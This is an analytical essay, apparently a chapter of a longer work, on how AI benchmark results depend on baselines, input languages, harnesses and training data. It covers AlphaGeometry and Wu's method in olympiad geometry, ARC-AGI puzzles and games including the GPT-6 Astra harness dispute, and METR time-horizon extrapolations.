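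In AlphaGeometry, a language model makes that choice. The rule engine first deduces everything it can. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the model proposes an extra point or line and the engine tries again. These two steps repeat until the system finds a proof or reaches a limit. The model is small, with 151 million parameters, and was trained only on geometry. To create the training data, Trinh and colleagues generated random figures, had the engine deduce facts about them and traced each fact back to what its proof needed. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems, about nine million of them with added points. Symbolic software produced the training data, as it did for the searchless chess network.

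### Ten problems, then fifteen

AlphaGeometry's lead on the 30 problems shrinks a good deal with a stronger baseline.

| Baseline | Solved, out of 30 | AlphaGeometry's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first published | 10 | 15 |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 | 10 |
| Rule engine with human-designed heuristics | 18 | 7 |
| Rerun Wu's method plus rule engine | 21 | 4 |

Trinh and colleagues gave Wu's method 48 hours per problem. Sinha and colleagues gave it five minutes, and it solved 14 of its 15 problems within five seconds each. Both groups appear to have used the same program, Java Geometry Expert (JGEX). Sinha and colleagues don't explain why they did better with less time. A likely cause is that they translated the problems into JGEX's format by hand, since the efficiency of algebraic methods depends on the choice of coordinates and the order of the variables (Shen, Guo and colleagues,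 2026, *MechGeo*).

Even a score of 15 may understate what Wu's method can do. JGEX could not state four of the 30 problems, so the method solved 15 of the 26 it attempted. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that in theory it can decide all 30. Its failures therefore came more from the software, the memory and the time limit than from the mathematics.

The software has had little attention. Researchers lost interest in Wu's method partly because it is slow and partly because people learn little from reading its algebra, according to *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). JGEX has more than 108,000 lines of code, but its main programmer last changed it in July 2018, and only very slightly, according to *Open Source Prover in the Attic* (2024). Results also depend on which program is used. Another prover, described in *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic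 Methods in Geometry* (2012), contains only part of Wu's method and so can't prove some theorems that JGEX can.

Reported results for Gröbner bases, a related algebraic method, show a similar discrepancy. Trinh and colleagues report that it solved four of the 30 problems, but Sinha and colleagues mention a master's thesis in which Peter Novotný used it to prove 11 of 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003. The two results don't contradict each other, because Novotný added the non-degeneracy conditions by hand and the problems were mostly different. They suggest that algebraic methods do better when someone puts more work into applying them.

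The 21 in the table is a less clear case. Sinha and colleagues call the combination classic, but Trinh and colleagues had only just built the component for angles, ratios and distances, which raised the rule engine's score from seven to 14. With the older engine, the combination would have solved between 15 and 21 problems. I therefore estimate AlphaGeometry's lead over the older combination at four to ten problems, not 15.

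Somebody could probably have solved most of these 14 problems well before 2024, if memory allowed, because a computer 50 times slower than the laptop would take about four minutes on a problem that takes the laptop five seconds. A chart that starts from the published baseline shows a record of ten followed by a jump to 25. The true record was probably higher and could have been set earlier, which makes the rise smaller and more gradual.

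Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so running both solves 27. That is above the 25.9 that Trinh and colleagues estimate for an average gold medallist, while AlphaGeometry alone was just below it. (They converted contestants' partial marks into fractions of a problem, whereas a program gets all or nothing.)

### The same score without a neural network

The strongest challenge to the neural explanation came in December 2025. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced AlphaGeometry's language model with random choices of extra points and solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, uses hand-written heuristics, has no neural network and runs on ordinary processors. It solved 28.

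HAGeo draws the figure with coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet in one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds some of the points it finds this way and runs the rule engine again, up to 4,096 times per problem. A coincidence in the drawing isn't a proof, so the engine still has to derive the conclusion by its rules.

Random points worked this well partly because the new rule engine was more than 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could test many more suggestions. The language models in AlphaGeometry's successor also depend on repeated attempts. They solved only two of 26 problems that need extra points when they made one suggestion at a time without search, but nine with 32 samples. Much of the success that people credit to the network's insight may therefore come from quick testing. However, HAGeo isn't evidence of what the older paradigm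 could do before 2024, because its engine builds on AlphaGeometry's.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem. One step relies on three points lying on a line, which the proof never establishes. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems. The combined total with Wu's method would also drop by one, to 26, unless Wu's method solved that problem too.

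On Duan and colleagues' own set of 409 olympiad problems, which are harder on average, HAGeo solved 263 and AlphaGeometry 177. This time AlphaGeometry was the older system being run by other researchers. Duan and colleagues ran it on 64 processor cores and one graphics chip, keeping 16 candidate approaches at a time, whereas Trinh and colleagues had used 10,000 processor workers, four graphics chips per problem and 512 candidates. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, cutting the candidates to eight lowered the score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21. The 177 may therefore be too low for the same reason as the first score for Wu's method, although adding random points instead solved 204 with roughly the same computing resources.

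The best neural systems remain slightly ahead on the original 30 problems, but a lead of two is very little evidence that they are stronger. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists full scores for AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry, another system with a neural guide. Chervonyi and colleagues also used a larger set of all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 for technical reasons. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27, but Duan and colleagues give no score for HAGeo on this set.

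### What the input language leaves out

All these systems take problems written in a formal language. AlphaGeometry's language expresses the goal of proving two angles of a triangle equal as `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. It can express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the 30-problem set contains only problems that it can express. AlphaGeometry 2's language covers 88%, but it still can't express problems involving inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or figures with an arbitrary number of points.

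A system can solve more problems because its language covers more of them, even if its reasoning is no better. Of the 50 problems in the set, the original language covers about 33, and AlphaGeometry solved 27 of those, or 82%. The new language covers 44, and at the same success rate AlphaGeometry would have solved 36. So the wider language alone could account for about nine of the 15 additional problems solved. This is a rough estimate, since the newly covered problems may be harder than the rest.

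People still do much of the translation, much as they coded medical findings for INTERNIST-1. Chervonyi and colleagues had Google's Gemini translate the 44 problems, and it succeeded on 33. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4o could produce a translation that passed a numerical check for less than 20% of the problems they had collected.

Small ambiguities cause many of the errors. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, on the segment between them, or on the segment but not at its ends. Shen and colleagues built a system, MechGeo, in which language models translate problems into Lean, a general language for mathematics whose software checks every step of a proof. It translated 43 past IMO problems and proved 29 of them (67%) as translated. It found counterexamples to the other 14, which showed that those translations were false. After experts repaired those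 statements, MechGeo proved all 14.

The systems also differ in what they return. AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable enough that a coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions from 2000 and 2015. Wu's method returns a remainder of zero, which amounts to a yes, after algebra that nobody would want to read. But a computer can check an algebraic answer even if it gives a person no insight. MechGeo has an algebra program look for multipliers that build the conclusion out of the given facts. For the square, they are c, d, -a and 1:

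ce + df - ac = c(e) + d(f - d) - a(c - a) + (d² - a²)

Every bracket on the right is zero in a square, so the left side is zero too. Lean can confirm such an identity by multiplying it out. Parts of the proofs by MechGeo's language models thus rely on the same general kind of algebra as Wu's method.

### Olympiad problems in ordinary language

General language models read the problem as the contestants do and write out a full solution. At first they did very poorly. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 problems, and Chervonyi and colleagues list a score of zero out of 50 for o1.

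Google's entry at the 2024 IMO still used formal languages. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, and experts translated the other five into Lean by hand for a second system, AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the solutions by the official rules. The entry solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, but took two to three days.

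In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores working from the ordinary text of the problems. The companies said that IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the IMO organisers had received its solutions for grading. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each also scored 42 out of 42. His evidence is weaker because he ran the test himself and announced the scores on LinkedIn.

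These marks cover algebra, number theory and combinatorics as well as geometry, so they can't be compared directly with 25 or 28 out of 30. The two sets of results overlap very little. Problem 2 of 2026 was a geometry problem, so a model with full marks must have solved it, and MechGeo proved it in Lean. Testing a current language model on the old 30 problems wouldn't show much either, because their solutions have been public for years and may be in its training data. Wu's method and HAGeo have no training data, so testing them on old problems doesn't raise this concern. A clean comparison needs new problems, but the IMO sets only one or two geometry problems a year, so it alone would take at least 15 years to supply another 30.

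## ARC puzzles: how much of a score belongs to the harness

The ARC benchmarks, which consist of visual puzzles and games, avoid the shortage of unseen olympiad problems by keeping many of their own tasks hidden. But on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on 55 hidden games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another, so neither score measures the model alone. Older ARC results depend just as much on what people built into their programs and on the puzzles they used for training.

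### A puzzle in one row

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) introduced the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

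In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The version below shrinks this to a single row, with 0 for the background, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 2 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 1 0 |
| Test | 1 0 0 2 0 | ? |

The answer is 1 2 0 0 0. Example 1 fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but Example 2 does not. "Move red to the right until something stops it" fits both examples, but in the test it would send red to the edge of the grid, away from blue. Most people would choose "move red to blue" because they see two objects, one moving until it touches the other. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of this kind, such as objects, contact, counting up to about ten and simple geometry.

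Someone has to supply that knowledge to a search program as operations on grids. If the program's library contains "move one object until it touches another", it can solve this puzzle in one step. Otherwise it has to build the move from smaller operations, and a library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five.

### Buying skill with knowledge or data

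Chollet made the puzzles because he thinks skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence. A person who plays excellent chess must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. A program can play just as well without that ability, because its builders can write in the knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or supply more training data. His extreme example is a program that stores past situations with a good action for each, and in a new situation repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it hardly generalizes.

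He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, it is the average over many tasks of

skill × generalization difficulty/(prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training covered. Chollet measures knowledge and experience relative to the information in the shortest solution. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at tasks of equal generalization difficulty. Both start with 10% of that information, but the first takes in another 40% and the second another 90%. By this measure the first program is twice as intelligent, because it used half as much information in total.

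Chollet accepts that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. ARC only tries to control for it, by requiring little knowledge and hiding the test puzzles. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. It is informative about intelligence only as long as nobody has found a way to score well without it.

There are also doubts about the definition and the test. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but may not cover everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not shown that success at ARC predicts success at anything else, and called his hopes for it "highly speculative".

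### ARC-AGI-1 from brute force to language models

A competitor known as icecuber won the first public contest, in 2020, with a program that used a hand-written library of grid operations. The program searched for combinations of these operations that reproduced the example outputs. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 20% of the private puzzles. No deep-learning entry got above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles.

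That 20% understates what hand-written search could do at the time, just as the published record understated Wu's method in geometry. Between them, the entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, and the teams behind those solutions all used some form of brute-force search. A program combining the entries would have needed to pick the right answer from many candidates, so 49% is an upper limit on its score.

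Progress was slow until 2024, when two ways of combining neural networks with search or adaptation did much better. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. His harness ran them on the puzzle's examples, kept the most promising and had GPT-4o fix their errors. GPT-4o solved 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 43% inside this harness. A team called the ARChitects used test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. They took an eight-billion-parameter language model and trained it on many altered copies of the puzzles.

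All the scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run the contests and test commercial models. They cover the semi-private set, 100 puzzles that the public can't see but that companies' servers have processed.

| System | Score | Supplied by hand | Training on ARC-like puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 | 17% | Grid operations and search | None | Low, no price given |
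| Greenblatt with GPT-4o, 2024 | 43% | Prompts; rules for testing and fixing programs | None added to GPT-4o | At most about $20 |
| ARChitects, 2024 | 56% | Ways of altering puzzles and choosing answers | Extensive, including each test puzzle's examples | About $0.10 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples, December 2024 | 75.7% | Prompt | 75% of the public training puzzles | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples, December 2024 | 87.5% | Prompt | Same | $4,560 |
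| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 92.5% | Prompt | Unknown | $2.33 |

The costs per puzzle for Greenblatt and the ARChitects are the contest limits divided by the number of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues value the computing for a contest entry at about $10, while the separate leaderboard for commercial models allowed $10,000. They conclude that a score now reflects an approach together with its computing budget, not the approach alone. They estimate that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars.

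ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of OpenAI's o3 preview. One used 172 times as much computing as the other and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, an average gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of computing. Paying a person to solve the puzzles cost about $5 each.

The prices are uncertain because o3 wasn't on sale yet. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original cost of the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles as $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize now lists $167 per puzzle, but its own token count and price give about $22, so the $167 looks like a mistake.

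The name "o3" also refers to more than one model. OpenAI confirmed that the version it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced a harder set of puzzles, lists the released o3 at 53% on a medium setting, below the ARChitects' 56%. A chart could therefore show "o3" at 53%, 75.7% or 87.5%.

Chollet argued that o3 was a breakthrough and suggested that it searches through possible chains of reasoning, a little as AlphaZero searches through moves. He presented this as speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. If he is right, the return of search explains part of the gain, although no person wrote the list of operations that the search uses.

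By 2026, a score slightly higher than o3's cost about one 6,800th as much. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at its lowest setting for $0.67 a puzzle, compared with $4,560 for o3. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and examines whether models that solve a puzzle can reuse its rule in closely related cases.

Some of the later gains may come from training on ARC-like puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that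 the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much, or whether Google generated more. The model could have learned the colours from public code and discussions of ARC.

ARC-AGI-1 is unusually good for comparing paradigms because a hand-written search program, a small trained network and large reasoning models all attempted the same 100 puzzles. Even so, the early rate of progress was a poor guide to later scores. The contest record rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the end of 2023, or about four points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 37% by the end of 2024. By then, the best contest entry had scored 55.5%, and o3 had scored 87.5% on a similar set.

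A high score on ARC-AGI-1 was also a poor predictor of performance on slightly harder puzzles in the same format. On ARC-AGI-2, icecuber's program scored 1.6%, the ARChitects 2.5% and the released o3 3.0%, all below the 5% threshold under which ARC Prize treats scores as noise. Opus 4.8 later reached 72%, so newer models could do well on the harder puzzles too, though by then ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had also been public for over a year.

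### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and each turn either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or the controls. The player has to work out the rules by experimenting, then use them in later, harder levels.

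The score measures how few actions a system needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, it earns

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number, so finishing a level is worth at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

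ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Small agents against language models in 2025

Before the launch, ARC Prize held a 30-day contest on six early games. Teams could practise on three and were judged on the other three, which they couldn't see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the results.

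| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, small network | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves with rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | LLM with hand-written operations | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
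| Play Zero Agent | LLM with video, random moves | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | LLM, crashed often | 1 | 3.70% | 79 |

StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel are both closer to search than to a language model. As it plays, StochasticGoose learns which actions change the picture and then tries those more often. In one practice game, it clicked almost 350 times without effect before finding which cells responded. Blind Squirrel keeps a map of every state it has seen and avoids actions that lead in circles or do nothing.

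The ranking depends on whether agents are compared by levels completed or by score, which rewards efficiency. The four agents without an LLM completed the most levels, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* states that teams competed on levels. Fluxonian would have placed second by score. It used about a twentieth as many actions as StochasticGoose.

In 2025, small specialised agents beat the LLM agents in the same contest on the same hidden games. This is weak evidence about the best language models of the time, because three volunteer teams built the LLM agents and one agent kept crashing. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* mentions an OpenAI researcher's claim that ChatGPT agent could solve the first public game, but that game was not one of the three hidden ones.

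StochasticGoose's 12.58% came from a contest that used preliminary scoring and only three games, so it isn't comparable with the 0.50% that the best language model scored at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize also found that some preview games were too easy for random search. For the full benchmark, it rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

StochasticGoose's successor does use a language model. According to ARC Prize, the same group, Tufa Labs, entered the 2026 contest with an agent that is built on an open model with 27 billion parameters and writes code as it plays. Tufa Labs said that its gains came from better models and that hand-made tools hurt performance.

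### What a harness can add

At the launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, which began: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each model could carry its replies forward from turn to turn but had no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%.

ARC Prize had already seen how much a harness could change a score. It hired researchers to build harnesses targeting three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. The example doesn't quite show this, because the game where Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% isn't one of the three targeted. The harness may instead help in some new games and not in others.

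Other developers also reported large gains. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games for $1,005 with Symbolica's harness, compared with 0.25% for $8,900 without it. ARC Prize did not verify this result. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released its own harness, which scores 100% on those games by replaying a person's moves.

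A harness can also help without containing any knowledge of the games. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model saw its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

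OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older part of a long conversation (compaction) instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI had an interest in the result and ended by recommending its own API, but ARC Prize's tests of the next model confirmed that these settings matter.

### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

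ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal. It works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction, the two features from OpenAI's July post. Neither feature contains hints about the games.

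ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
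| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Provider Adapter harness still scores 96.7% with no reasoning, 34 points above the Standard harness at max. For Astra on this test, the choice of harness therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $342 a game versus $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

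Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with private reasoning off than at the low setting. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model does more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, it may reason just enough in private that useful conclusions are missing from its notes. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and this one would need testing.

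OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and effectively reached human parity. ARC Prize confirms the 96% figure, but for Astra running in the Provider Adapter harness. It adds that it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

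Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made this comparison, later noted that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

| Model, 2026 | Official score | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | Minimal, launch prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | Minimal, revised prompt |
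| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | Minimal |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 belongs with the minimal-harness results, because ARC Prize did not announce regular reporting of Provider Adapter scores until Astra. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the harness software maker Strands Agents, also contrasts it with the 99.95% the company says it got from the same model. That self-reported figure presumably comes from the public games, since outsiders don't have the others.

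Even the minimal harness has changed slightly. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it revised the prompt because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the original differently from other models. The scores of 0.50% and 62.7% are therefore closely but not exactly comparable, though the rise is so large that the change in wording probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Fixing the harness or allowing the best one

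ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every model gets the same interface. If each company used its own interface, a higher score could come from a better model or just from more engineering. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, so it counts poor note-taking as a weakness of the model.

OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, so it should use the settings that people use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, keep the model's reasoning and compact long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. A fixed harness isn't neutral if it suits some models' training better than others'. It may also make the comparison with people unfair, because ARC Prize's human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

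For a trend in models, ARC Prize's rule is the better one, because a change of harness in the middle of the series would look like progress in the models. The strongest example is Opus 4.6. If Symbolica's result is right, a series of best-harness scores would have started at about 36% in March 2026, not 0.50%. Going from 0.50% in March to 99.9% in September credits the models with gains that a harness could already provide at the start. (Symbolica used the public games, which are easier, so the true starting point on the hidden games was probably lower than 36%.)

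The Standard harness's score is too low for predicting what people can do with AI, because anyone who uses OpenAI's interface can turn on both settings, and doing so costs less than leaving them off. Noqta reports a rule from Chollet that suits such predictions. He rejects harnesses made specially for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every user, if testers report them along with the cost.

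Running every model with both harnesses would be better than choosing one, and ARC Prize now plans to report both. The results so far suggest that the effects of model and harness don't simply add up. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 to Astra's on the hidden games at the max setting. Part of that difference may come from the games, and a model near 100% has little room to improve. The same problem came up with software and hardware in the SAT solvers.

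### A rule for a program that is nearly all harness

The Standard harness can't test icecuber's program, which has no general model to read a prompt and was written entirely by hand for the puzzles. ARC Prize's main ranking also excludes systems made specially for its tests, which rules out almost every search program. The rule is sensible for comparing language models, but it means the ranking can't show whether they are better than search.

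Allowing any harness would admit the search program, but also the program that replays a person's moves. The two differ in whether the builder had seen the test. A fair rule would therefore treat the program, its data and any trained network as one system, which the builders would have to finish before anyone saw the hidden tasks. Every system would get the same time and computing power, and the builders would have to disclose what they wrote by hand and which similar tasks they trained on.

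In the 2024 contest, each entry had 12 hours to solve 100 private puzzles on one machine with a single graphics chip and no internet access. Large commercial models could not take part because they run on their companies' servers. The best brute-force search solved 40% of the puzzles, and the ARChitects' trained network solved 53.5%. These scores are a much fairer comparison of the two approaches than icecuber's 17% against o3's 87.5%, because o3's cost per puzzle was hundreds of times an entire contest entry's budget.

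Disclosure would remain the hardest part to enforce. Chollet's formula requires knowing how many ARC-like puzzles went into a commercial model, which nobody outside the company can check. A library of grid operations is easier to assess because anyone can read it and see what its author knew.

The formula also distinguishes search programs that use knowledge a person supplied before the test, such as Icecuber's operations, from programs a model writes during the test, though the two may look alike. In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, in which it could run its own code. During a maze game with guards, Astra worked out the rules, then wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. By Chollet's standard, the credit for a program goes to whoever had to understand the problem to write it, which in the maze game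 was mostly the model. Part of the credit still belongs to PRO-LONG, because the human testers had no way to run code.

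## Language-model trends: what a few years of data can show

Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, which is too short a record to show a long-run rate. METR's time-horizon series is much longer, running from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, before METR added far longer tasks to the test in November. But only three of its points (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2023. Horizons grew from two seconds to 16 hours, a factor of almost 30,000, so the series is strong evidence of very fast growth. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of that growth, and different ways of extrapolating it give dates years apart.

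### Three doubling times from one series

METR's January 2026 update gives a different doubling time for each starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The last column starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and ends at 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. That increase takes about 3.4 doublings (log2(167/16)). Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the slowest rate puts month-long tasks in early 2028 and the fastest puts them in early 2027. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, the original extrapolation gave 2030.

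The trend since 2024 gives the rate most relevant to today's methods, but it also depends most on details of the test. In January METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take eight hours or more. It didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the longest trend joins their old values to the new ones. That trend hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

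Errors in the human times also matter most over short windows. METR measured the human time for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of five minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 months later in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That is six doublings, or one every 93 days. If METR overestimated the human times for long tasks by a factor of two, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled only five times, and the doubling time would rise by 20%, to 112 days. Measured from GPT-2, the doubling time would rise by 8%, from 187 days to 202. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that this kind of error could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

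Random errors in the human times are less worrying. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

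So far the rate since 2024 has predicted better than the long-run rate. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the long-run rate gives about eight hours for March 2026, and the rate since 2024 gives about 14. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

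This is only one model, though, and there are reasons to expect the fast rate to end. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and that this share can't keep growing at the same pace once it is large. This argument relies on information about the source of the gains, which the dates and horizons don't contain.

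### An S-curve with a ceiling of about 200 minutes

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a slowdown about as well as an exponential. They took 15 models that had led METR's chart, ten of them from 2024 and 2025, and fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shape:

h = c/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date, r sets how steep the curve is, and c is the ceiling. The turning point t0 is the date when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At that date the exponent is zero, so h is c/2, half the ceiling.

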